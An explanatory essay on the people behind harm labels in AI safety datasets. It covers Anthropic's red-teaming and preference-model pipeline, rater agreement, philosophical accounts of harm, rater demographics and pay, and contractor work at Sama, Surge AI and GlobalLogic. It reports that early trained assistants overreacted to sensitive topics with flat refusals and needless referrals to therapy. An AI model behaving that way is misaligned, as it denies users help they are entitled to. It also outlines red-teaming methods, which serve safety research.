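# Whose Judgments of Harm Fill Harmlessness and Red-Team Datasets

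## How does a judgment of harm become training data?

Companies that build chat assistants train them in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue a threat as fluently as a thank-you letter, so in the second stage developers adjust it toward answers that people prefer. Part of this second stage concerns harm and uses harm labels, which are recorded judgments that a prompt or response is harmful, or more harmful than another. The people who give these labels are called raters. Some are crowdworkers, who find the work through open online platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork or Prolific. Others are contractors, whom a data-labelling firm employs or engages on behalf of an AI company. In some pipelines, a language model called an AI feedback model supplies the label instead of a person.

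The AI company Anthropic described one such pipeline in two papers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) explains how the company gathered the labels, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) explains how it used them.

### From a conversation to a reward

The data begin with red-teaming, in which a person tries to make a model produce harmful output. In the procedure of Ganguli and colleagues, a red-teamer first wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the assistant gave two candidate replies. The red-teamer also judged these replies, picking the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Each pick produced a harmlessness comparison, a pair of responses to the same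 conversation with one marked as more harmful.

Neither team defined "harmful" for its raters. Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective to define and let the red-teamers decide. Bai and colleagues likewise let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, hoping that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set that researchers had checked more closely.

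A comparison ranks two replies but doesn't show whether both are harmless or both are appalling. An absolute safety rating does, because the rater judges one response or one conversation by itself. The rating can be a yes or no, as in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an earlier collection of conversations in which each reply by the AI is labeled harmful or not harmful. It can also be a grade, as when Ganguli and colleagues asked red-teamers at the end of each conversation how far they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Absolute ratings are weaker in one respect, since each rater has to decide where harmful begins, and two people who would rank every pair identically can still draw that line in different places. Ganguli and colleagues also asked red-teamers directly how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could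 act on them, but saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them. This is unfortunate, because those two questions were the closest to measuring damage in the world.

The comparisons then go into a preference model. This is a second model, trained on comparisons to give each response a score. For harm labels the direction flips: the rater marks the worse reply, and training raises the score of the other one. Only differences between scores carry meaning, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing. If d is the score of one response minus the score of its rival, the preference model predicts that the share of raters who favour the first response will be

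1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

At d = 0, the formula gives one half. It can also be used to find the score gap from the share of raters who agree. If 7 in 10 raters judge the first response less harmful, setting the formula equal to 0.7 gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 9 in 10 agree, d rises to about 2.2. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so for a kind of pair on which raters split seven to three, the best fit is a gap of about 0.85. In practice, the red-teamer having the conversation is usually the only person who judges a given pair, so the preference model has to estimate these shares from single judgments on many similar pairs.

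The gap in score between two responses reflects how predictably raters prefer one of them, and severity affects the gap only by making their choice more predictable. If nearly everyone finds one reply slightly ruder than another, that pair can end up with a wider gap than a pair in which seven raters in ten see a serious danger and three miss it. Bai and colleagues built an interface that let raters indicate how strong their preference was, but they discarded comparisons with the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. Among the comparisons they kept, a mild preference counted as much in training as a strong one.

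The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant responds to a prompt, the preference model scores the response, and training uses that score as a reward to shift the assistant toward higher-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting behaviour, though they thought it made little difference at the strength they chose. A language model had written 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts in their training runs. No human rates the replies at this stage. The preference model scored the replies to all the prompts by generalising from crowdworkers' choices in other comparisons. A developer can also use the scores without further training. Ganguli and colleagues used a method called rejection sampling, in which the model drafted sixteen replies and the system kept only the two that the preference model scored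 as least harmful.

A reward of this kind is only as good as the judgments behind it. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on data held back from training and found the predicted shares reasonably accurate, though slightly too cautious when the training mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. They said the scores forecast what people will prefer, provided that the crowdworkers represent those people well. They also found that the scores became less trustworthy as training pushed the assistant toward very high scores.

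A detail of the labelling task can affect how the finished assistant behaves. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained assistants overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to the instruction to pick the *more* harmful reply. Conversations grew steadily more harmful, so the data held many examples of what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, almost none of a thoughtful answer to a bad request. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high score. The researchers had hoped for an assistant more like a hostage negotiator, which would explain what is wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it.

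### Agreement between raters

If harm labels recorded a plain fact about a response, careful raters would mostly give the same ones. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label. Percentage agreement, the obvious measure, can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

Take two raters who read the same 100 replies, and let each mark 10 of them as harmful. Suppose that they coincide on a single reply. They agree about that one and about the 81 that neither marked, which makes 82 per cent agreement and sounds respectable. But two people who scattered ten marks each at random would also expect to agree on 82 replies, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The statistic called kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

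kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Kappa is zero for these two raters. If each had marked 50 replies as harmful and they had still agreed on 82, we would expect them to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.64. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a health-care study, raters agreed 97 per cent of the time on one item, but its kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. Harm labels can show the same gap between agreement and kappa when most of the responses in a sample are innocuous.

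Researchers often call kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These bands are a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them, acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how many points the rating scale has. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of attacks, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.32 on the five-point success scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

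Kappa is also limited because it compares raters only with each other, whatever scale they use. Two raters who mark every reply containing a swear word, and nothing else, will agree perfectly, but checking whether they have found the harmful replies requires some account of what harm is.

### Harm and offence

Legal and political philosophers have long argued about what counts as harm, because they wanted to know what a state may forbid. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against one of its members only "to prevent harm to others", a rule now known as the harm principle. On this view the state may stop someone from beating or robbing another person, but not from smashing up their own belongings merely because a neighbour finds the idea distasteful. Mill relied on examples and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out,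 never gave a general definition of harm.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, worked from a definition of harm that lawyers already used. To harm a person is to invade one of their interests, and a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in health and enough money to live on, because whatever else they want depends on these. Disappointment alone is not harm, so a football fan with no bet on the match is not harmed when the team loses. In his later work on the criminal law, Feinberg described harm as a setback to interests and added that the setback must result from someone's wrongful conduct. A shopkeeper who loses trade to a rival with better goods has not been harmed, because ordinary competition is not wrongful.

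Feinberg classed offence among experiences that are unhappy but "not necessarily harmful", in a passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023). It consists of unpleasant states of mind that everyone dislikes but that do not exactly hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still accepted serious offence, alongside harm, as a ground for criminal prohibition, whereas Mill's official position allowed only harm.

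The difference between harm and offence is clearest when the injured person knows nothing. Feinberg imagined someone spreading a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. He never hears of it and feels no distress, yet the libel damages his interest in a good reputation. He reasoned that people mostly want certain things to be so, and the pleasure of knowing it is an extra. Events can therefore set back a person's interests without affecting anyone's feelings, whereas offence requires somebody to feel it.

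Critics of this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complain that it explains one unclear notion, harm, by another, interests. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's interests lie in pleasant experience, in getting what they want, or in goods such as dignity that matter whether or not anyone wants them. If only pleasant experience counts, an unpleasant state of mind is a small setback, so offence is a minor harm. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed instead that to harm people is to reduce their prospects, which covers a lost job but doesn't fit a passing pain well. Philosophers developed all these accounts to decide what the law may forbid, a weightier task than grading chatbot replies. Still, the accounts differ mostly on borderline cases, and on any of them, an accusation that makes an innocent person lose their job is a harm.

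An invented example shows how the distinction arises when a labeller compares two replies. A user asks an assistant to write to a former flatmate's employer, falsely claiming that the flatmate stole from the people they lived with. Reply A refuses and calls the user a pathetic little coward. Reply B is courteous and supplies a well-written, believable message, ready to send. Reply A offends whoever reads it and may do more serious harm to a user who is already struggling. Reply B injures the flatmate, who may lose the job and never find out why. The flatmate is an absent party, someone whom a response could injure but who takes no part in the conversation or the labelling.

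A rater now has to click on the more harmful reply. The rater can see the insult on the screen but has to imagine the flatmate's loss, by picturing an employer who reads the message and believes it. The instructions may not help much. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, asked their red-teamers to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which puts offense and harm in the same list. If 7 raters in 10 choose A, the insulting refusal, as the more harmful, the preference model learns to score B about 0.85 higher, and training nudges the assistant toward polite help with defamation. If 7 in 10 choose B, training nudges it toward refusing with an insult, because neither reply was a civil refusal, which would have been the decent answer. The raters' kappa could be the same in both cases. The dataset records only which reply the rater chose, so a person who opens it later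 cannot tell whether the rater was thinking of the flatmate, reacting to the word "coward", or hurrying to the next task.

Most real comparisons are easier than this one because the dangerous reply is also unpleasant to read. If a reply cheerfully explains how to poison a neighbour, a rater who responds only to the unpleasantness will still mark the right reply. A dataset full of such pairs can look sound even when it is unclear whether its raters were responding to the danger or the unpleasantness. Telling the two apart requires pairs like the flatmate example, where the more harmful reply is the less offensive one. Those pairs can show whether raters mark the reply that would hurt someone outside the conversation or the one that bothers them, and whether a different set of raters would have marked the other.

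## Who labelled the published datasets?

A handful of projects from 2022 and 2023 described their raters in enough detail to compare them. Two overlapping projects are Anthropic's. Ganguli and colleagues collected attacks on the company's assistant, and Bai and colleagues trained new assistants on comparisons from attacks of this kind, along with comparisons about helpfulness. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) describes a public dataset of questions and answers that a team in China marked as safe or unsafe and ranked for harmlessness. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model adjusted to follow instructions, can also be compared, but its raters put harmlessness first only when they tested the finished model. Bai and colleagues note that the project had no harmlessness training.

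| Dataset | Year | Number of raters | Recruitment | Country | Pay | Demographics disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 30 "select" workers and a larger general group | Mechanical Turk (Masters qualification) and Upwork | United States for Mechanical Turk | "Significantly above" California's minimum wage | Survey of 115 general and 28 select workers |
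| Red-team data, Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | 324 | 307 from Mechanical Turk, 17 from Upwork | United States | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations; $20 an hour on Upwork | Survey of 115, apparently the same one |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI | 2022 | About 40 | Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, with a screening test | Several, including the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States | Rate not given | Survey of 19 |
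| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | 2023 | About 70 | Full-time annotators with commercial experience | China | $7.02 to $9.09 an hour | College-level education and good English |

### Finding and vetting the raters

Anthropic's red team consisted of 324 people in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues found 307 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. The team carried out 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022.

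Red-teamers continued each conversation from the reply they had marked as more harmful, so they had a reason to mark whichever reply would help the attack, even if the other was more harmful when read alone. Having attackers choose has some merit because they know what their requests were really for, but they are hardly neutral judges of the result. Outside reviewers re-rated a sample, and agreement on whether the attacks had succeeded rose slightly when the researchers left out the attacker's own rating.

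Those reviewers all came from a pool of about 15 Upwork workers with whom the research team kept in daily contact. Three of them read each of 1,000 attacks, under 3 per cent of the total. For the other attacks, the only human judgment on record is the attacker's.

Bai and colleagues recruited more selectively. They began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants based on their past work. They also tried the platform's general and international workforce and found the data considerably worse. They relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study, so a rather casual test helped exclude workers outside the United States from labelling this data for harm.

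The researchers then looked at their most productive workers, roughly 20 people who had by then produced about 80 per cent of the combined helpfulness and harm data. They read these people's conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project. They banned a few others whose work was very poor. The select group eventually grew to about 30 people, roughly half of them from Upwork.

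The researchers relied on a conjecture that people who wrote well and drew the AI into more interesting discussions would also be better judges of which reply was helpful or harmless. They never chose workers by the quality of their harm labels. They had tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations, but agreement between author and reviewer turned out to be a poor guide to quality, because authors who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores. This is a fair reason for not ranking workers by agreement, but it leaves the conjecture untested. The conjecture also seems more plausible for helpfulness than for harm. A good writer will probably notice when an answer is muddled, but may be no quicker than anyone else to think of someone it could harm, such as the former flatmate who loses a job.

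Much of the harm labelling may not have had even this check. Bai and colleagues regularly gave high-priority tasks to the select workers, whom they had picked for their judgment. The general group, which came from the same population of Mechanical Turk workers, worked on a less regular schedule and mainly did red-teaming. Select workers did some red-teaming too, but Bai and colleagues relied mainly on the general group for it.

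The harm labels also came mostly from one stage of the project. The base dataset, which the team collected with its first model, holds 42,000 comparisons about harm and 44,000 about helpfulness. The next batch added 52,000 about helpfulness and only 2,000 about harm, and the last added 22,000 about helpfulness and none about harm. In all, about 27 per cent of the comparisons concern harm. Bai and colleagues expected that the quality of their crowdworkers had improved as the project went on. If so, the harm labels benefited less than the helpfulness labels did.

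OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing candidates. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its own researchers, using 75 per cent agreement as a rough cutoff. It could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

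This tests raters on something much closer to harm than prose style is. However, OpenAI defined "sensitive" text as anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text, so a candidate could do well by being good at spotting offensive material. It isn't clear that someone selected this way would be any better at catching the believable accusation against the flatmate, which contains no offensive words. Selecting for agreement with the researchers also favours people who already see things as the company's staff do.

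For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues used full-time Chinese annotators who had labelled text for commercial machine-learning projects and had at least a college-level education and a good command of English. A quality control department rechecked their labels and kept in regular contact with the researchers. Ji and colleagues call the annotators crowdworkers, but they worked much more like contractors at a labelling firm, because labelling was their regular job and not something they could accept or decline task by task, as American red-teamers on Mechanical Turk could.

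### What the work paid

Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They estimated that workers could finish at least two sets an hour. At the lowest rate, that comes to $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage in 2022, and faster workers earned more. Freelancers on Upwork received $20 an hour whatever their speed. The researchers estimated that they spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.54 an attack, and thought that engineering and computing raised the cost of the dataset at least tenfold.

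How workers were paid also affected whose judgments the data contain. Upwork and Mechanical Turk supplied similar numbers of people to Bai and colleagues' select group, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons in a typical week. They opted into more tasks, and being paid by the task encouraged them to have quicker conversations. An Upwork freelancer who took time over a difficult pair therefore had less influence on the dataset than a Mechanical Turk worker who moved on.

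Ji and colleagues estimated that their annotators, who worked eight hours a day on weekdays, earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour at the June 2023 exchange rate. In dollars, that is roughly half of what Anthropic's red-teamers could earn, but it was about 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum wage, so the Chinese team was better paid by local standards. The only evidence about pay for InstructGPT is the raters' own opinion, with 17 of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreeing that it was fair.

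### What the surveys show

Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers completed Anthropic's demographic survey. Of these, 94 (81.7 per cent) described themselves as White, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic; the rest chose other categories or did not disclose their ethnicity. Seventy-four (64.3 per cent) had a college degree or more. None reported being under 25; 29 were aged 25 to 34, 39 were 35 to 44, 27 were 45 to 54, 16 were 55 to 64, two were older and two did not answer. Sixty were women and 54 were men.

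In the text of their paper, Ganguli and colleagues give slightly different figures, 79 per cent White and 66 per cent with a degree, without explaining the difference. The table is the better source because it gives the actual counts, but the conclusion is the same either way. The researchers compare their figures with US Census estimates of 75.8 per cent White and 32.9 per cent with a degree, and conclude that White people were slightly over-represented. The gap in education was larger, with graduates about twice as common among the respondents as in the country.

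The comparison of White shares also hides how few respondents identified as Hispanic. Nearly a fifth of the US population is Hispanic, but only one respondent in 115 chose that category. The survey appears to have allowed only one answer on ethnicity, so some Hispanic respondents may have ticked "White". Even so, the survey leaves almost no evidence of how Hispanic Americans judged these replies.

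Bai and colleagues report a survey of 115 "general workers" whose counts match the red team's almost line for line. The two papers apparently share one survey, so adding their counts together would count the same people twice. Of the 28 select workers, whom Bai and colleagues list separately, 19 were White, three were Asian, one was Black and one was Hispanic. Twenty had a degree, and none was over 54. Since the Upwork freelancers belonged to the select group, the 115 answers may leave out some of the people who red-teamed under closer supervision.

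OpenAI's raters were very different from Anthropic's. Nineteen of about 40 answered the survey, and roughly half of these described themselves as Southeast Asian and a third as White. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, ahead of Americans at 17 per cent. Nearly three quarters were under 35, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's respondents. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the figures show that the team was international and young but can't support much finer claims.

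The main account of the BeaverTails team doesn't include a similar breakdown, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the team had limited demographic diversity. They add that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the preferences in the data, even though the annotators tried to judge by "universal values". For later versions, they planned to recruit workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. This would have added people from outside China, but judging by Anthropic's experience, the new group could easily have been mostly White American graduates.

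All these surveys are also limited because they count people, not labels. A preference model is trained on labels, so a person who gives a thousand influences it far more than someone who gives ten. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link anyone's background to their attacks. They could not find out whether older and younger red-teamers marked different replies, or what share of the labels came from graduates.

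### Many labels from few people

About 50 of the red-teamers produced about 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged about 620 attacks each, while the other 274 people averaged about 28, so one prolific red-teamer counted as much as 22 occasional ones. Suppose ten of the 50 always mark an insulting refusal as more harmful than a polite, dangerous answer. If those ten are as active as the rest of the 50, about 220 of the 274 occasional workers would have to make the opposite judgment to balance them.

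The survey may contain little information about these fifty people, because more than 200 red-teamers did not answer it and in principle all fifty could be among them.

Statisticians have a standard way of describing what such concentration costs. Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, because the same habits and opinions lie behind them all. If there are n labels in total, each rater gives m of them, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater, the labels carry as much information about the average opinion as

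n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

labels from entirely separate people.

In a hypothetical dataset, 50 raters judge 600 replies each, producing 30,000 labels. If ρ were zero, these would count as 30,000 independent judgments, but with a correlation of only 0.05 they count as about 970. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 50 people would raise that figure only to just under 1,000, because the extra labels would mostly repeat the same opinions. Adding another 50 people who label 600 replies each would double the 970.

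This formula applies to averages, such as the share of replies that people would call harmful. A preference model also learns which words and topics go with which labels, so new conversations still help it, even when the same rater has already labelled others. Comparing replies also removes one source of similarity among a rater's labels, because the rater's threshold for harm doesn't affect which reply they judge more harmful. The comparisons still reflect how each rater weighs an insult against a danger, and more labels from the same rater won't correct that.

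Ranking several responses at once further reduces the number of independent judgments. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons from one person at one sitting. When OpenAI shuffled these comparisons together and treated them as separate examples, the model that learned to score responses overfitted in a single pass over the data and did worse on new examples. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together during training.

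BeaverTails contains 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. In the full version, each pair received an average of 3.34 labels from different annotators. This is an advantage over Anthropic's data, in which one person normally judged each comparison, because a second opinion can expose an eccentric one. Still, there were about 70 annotators, so each gave nearly 4,800 safety labels on average, not counting the dataset's 361,903 harmlessness comparisons. Those comparisons also depended partly on the safety labels. Annotators who ranked the responses could see which ones a colleague had marked as safe, and had to place those above the unsafe ones unless they flagged a mistake.

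Researchers still have good reasons to work with a small group. They can get to know 30 people, answer their questions and notice when someone's work declines, which is hardly possible with thousands of strangers. It also matters little that a few people do most of the labelling when nearly everyone would agree. Fifty raters are more than enough to establish that a working recipe for poison is worse than a refusal. On contested pairs, however, the label depends on who happens to do most of the work.

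Ganguli and colleagues checked whether their busiest workers had distorted the results. They refitted their analysis with a separate baseline for each red-teamer, so that someone unusually active or unusually good at breaking models could not skew the comparison between models. Their main findings about which types of assistant were harder to attack still held. This supports the ranking of the assistants, but it can't show that a different fifty people would have labelled the replies the same way. One of the two measures in that analysis was the harmlessness score from the preference model, which had learned harmlessness from the red team's own choices.

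The choices of those few people have also affected datasets and models outside Anthropic. The company released the red-team data in August 2022 and said that it would host the dataset without updating it, so anyone who downloads it gets judgments from 2021 and 2022. Ji and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's comparisons as a baseline for their own. They also built BeaverTails partly from the opening questions of Anthropic's red-team conversations and partly from questions in a Chinese safety collection. A small language model called Alpaca wrote new answers for the annotators in China to judge. Many of the questions therefore came from American crowdworkers, who could avoid any subject they found too upsetting. Child abuse and animal abuse were among the rarer subjects in the sample of attacks that Anthropic's reviewers tagged, and Ji and colleagues list both as under-represented in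 BeaverTails.

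## Who labels and red-teams for AI companies now?

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves described their 2022 raters and surveyed some of them. Much of the public evidence about the contractors who have worked on chatbots since then comes from journalists, a union's legal complaint and instructions that a labelling firm left publicly accessible online. Outsiders know more about the specialists who test whether new models will help with weapons or hacking, because some publish their findings.

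### Kenyan workers and a toxicity detector

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is one of the fullest accounts of safety labelling at an outside firm, though the work it describes ended in 2022. It draws on hundreds of pages of company documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. About three dozen people worked on them in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

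These workers sorted passages by content, and OpenAI used the results to train a toxicity detector, a separate program that recognises toxic text. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT, where it could stop a toxic reply before the user saw it. The company confirmed that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data. The work that Perrigo describes involved no harmlessness comparisons and no preference model. A later TIME profile of Richard Mathenge, one of the workers, could easily leave the mistaken impression that he and his colleagues ranked ChatGPT's answers, because it describes the aim as training ChatGPT "to avoid parroting" this material.

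This kind of detector learns to recognize a category of text. A description of a graphic killing counts as violence whether it appears in a threat or a crime novel, although only the threat puts anyone in danger. The courteous message accusing the flatmate of theft would have fallen outside all three teams' areas.

Even these categories were sometimes hard to apply. One worker read an explicit story that left unclear whether a character had consented, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document that records her question contains no reply.

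Sama and its workers disagree about the pace of the work. Three workers said the firm expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Without breaks, a worker labeling 250 passages a shift would have just over two minutes for each, which is too short to read 1,000 words carefully. At 70, the average would be nearly eight minutes. How far anyone should trust the labels depends a good deal on the true figure, which the published evidence doesn't settle.

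Perrigo and Sama also disagree about pay. Perrigo found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, whereas Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, could earn up to $1.44 an hour if they exceeded all their targets. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, benefits and senior staff.

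All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to keep working, but Sama said its therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty, but refusing would have been expensive for many of them. Junior labellers earned a basic $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for explicit content. When the project closed, most of the team moved to other work without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

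The project closed eight months early, after Sama had begun a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama said it withdrew because OpenAI's additional instructions referred to illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted illegal images of children. Four workers recalled that their managers had blamed bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI in March 2022, and in January 2023 it announced that it would stop all text labelling and content moderation. The case is good evidence of how OpenAI obtained harm labels for its first chatbot, but Sama's Kenyan teams are unlikely to have labelled anything for the models now on sale.

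### Instructions at Surge AI

Surge AI is a middleman between AI companies and the people who label their data. It hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, whose website advertises paid work training AI on a flexible schedule. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge AI's clients include Google and OpenAI, and the company told the magazine that it had made $1 billion in revenue the year before. Futurism reports that Surge AI's contractors have also helped train Anthropic's Claude.

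In July 2025, Inc. reported that anyone with the link could read an 83-page Surge document called "Updated Safety Guidance". The document told contractors how to judge chatbot replies on subjects from medicine to hate speech. Many of its rules distinguished between requests that sound alike. Under these rules, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" It should not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, but could describe how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but could tell a joke about gay people that did not insult them or put them at risk.

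The rule about break-ins protects the building's owner, who is absent, but it relies partly on how the question is worded, and a burglar can ask what "people" do as easily as anyone else. The limit on detail is more useful, because a vague answer tells a burglar little he didn't already know. The same is true of the gun rule. Under both rules, a rater has to judge how much practical help the reply gives, which is closer to judging damage than to judging whether the reply is unpleasant.

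The guidance also barred chatbots from encouraging illegal or violent behaviour that could harm the user "or other people". That wording improves on Anthropic's 2022 instructions to red-teamers because raters must consider people outside the conversation. A rater could use it against the false accusation about the flatmate if they recognised that sending the message might be illegal, which isn't always obvious. Futurism points out that laws vary from country to country.

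Other rules protected the user or the company. Chatbots could never give medical advice and had to send the user to a professional. Surge also told contractors to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labour, told Inc. that leaving this subject out reflected a belief in technical solutions. This may read too much into the rule, which covers only a chatbot's claims about a takeover. A firm could reasonably treat such talk as harmless and still worry about what AI systems might do.

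According to the document's introduction, most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and contractors who kept marking replies as unsafe when they personally thought them fine were probably misreading the rules or "overthinking it". So at least some contractors had applied a stricter standard than their own, presumably because they thought the firm wanted them to.

Inc. does not connect the document to a particular client or model, so it is hard to say which chatbots it affected. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But it was updated on 16 July 2024, a year before the article, and Inc. describes it as guidance for contract workers. Both accounts could be true if Surge wrote the first version years earlier and used the labels in its own experiments. The document shows how one large firm told people to judge harm in 2024, but it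 does not show what a current model learned from.

Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted the company. Scale AI, its main competitor, had left training material publicly accessible earlier in 2025 and began restricting access after Business Insider reported on it.

### Choosing, and declining, harmful work

Scale AI says that people who work through its Outlier platform help AI systems recognise and respond to harmful prompts, which it calls a relatively small part of their safety work. According to the company, these workers receive warnings before they see violent or abusive material, can leave a project without affecting their future work, and can attend weekly wellness sessions. The Sama case is a reason to want the workers' account as well, because OpenAI believed that similar protections existed in Nairobi, but the workers there remembered things differently.

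Google's contract raters appear to have a similar choice about harmful content, but less choice about other prompts. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a TechCrunch report on internal instructions for people who rate Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters could once skip prompts outside their expertise. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. They could still skip a prompt if too much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

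Consent is better for the raters, but it also affects who supplies the labels. If the people who find descriptions of abuse most disturbing decline the work, the judgments come from those who can tolerate it. Some of those who decline may have experienced abuse and know more about its effects. The rule on expertise creates a different problem, because someone without medical training can tell that a reply about medicines is rude but may miss a dangerous dose. A note that the rater lacked expertise helps only if someone reads it before using the label.

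GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi, manages around 1,800 people who rate, label and train Google's AI products, according to a union complaint reported by Eidelson (2025) in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. Some are "generalist raters", a team that began by rating Google's search results. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* explains that in 2023 the company added "super raters" for AI products, including writers and teachers, who review and rewrite Gemini's responses. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, the raters describe themselves as essential to both the safety and the accuracy of Google's AI. Many of the 1,800 may spend little time judging harm.

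The union filed its complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board in February 2025. It alleged that GlobalLogic had banned talk about pay from its internal social channels and fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, for raising the subject. Levario told Eidelson that the ban came after he circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to post memes but keep questions about money for private conversations. These are one side's allegations, and GlobalLogic did not immediately comment.

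Google answered that the raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. But if TechCrunch is right, Google decided which prompts they could skip. The arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who the raters are. A worker survey is one of the few ways to learn this without the company's help, and if the union is right, circulating one started the dispute that led to Levario losing his job.

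The table compares what Perrigo, Eidelson and Inc. reported about three of these workforces. The occupations of the GlobalLogic raters come from Outlook Business. A dash marks a fact missing from these reports.

| Fact | Sama | Surge AI | GlobalLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About three dozen | – | About 1,800, on all AI rating work |
| Country | Kenya | – | Not stated, but US labour law applies |
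| Age, sex and ethnicity | – | – | – |
| Education or occupation | – | "Many" with advanced degrees, according to Surge | Writers, teachers and other professionals among the super raters |
| Share of work that concerns harm | All of it | – | – |
| Instructions for judging harm | Three subject categories | Extracts from 83 pages | – |

Anthropic's 2022 survey let readers compare its raters with the US population. None of these reports allows a similar check. They are journalism about working conditions and leaked rules and can't fairly be expected to include a demographic survey, but the AI companies and labelling firms could supply one.

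### Specialists in weapons and hacking

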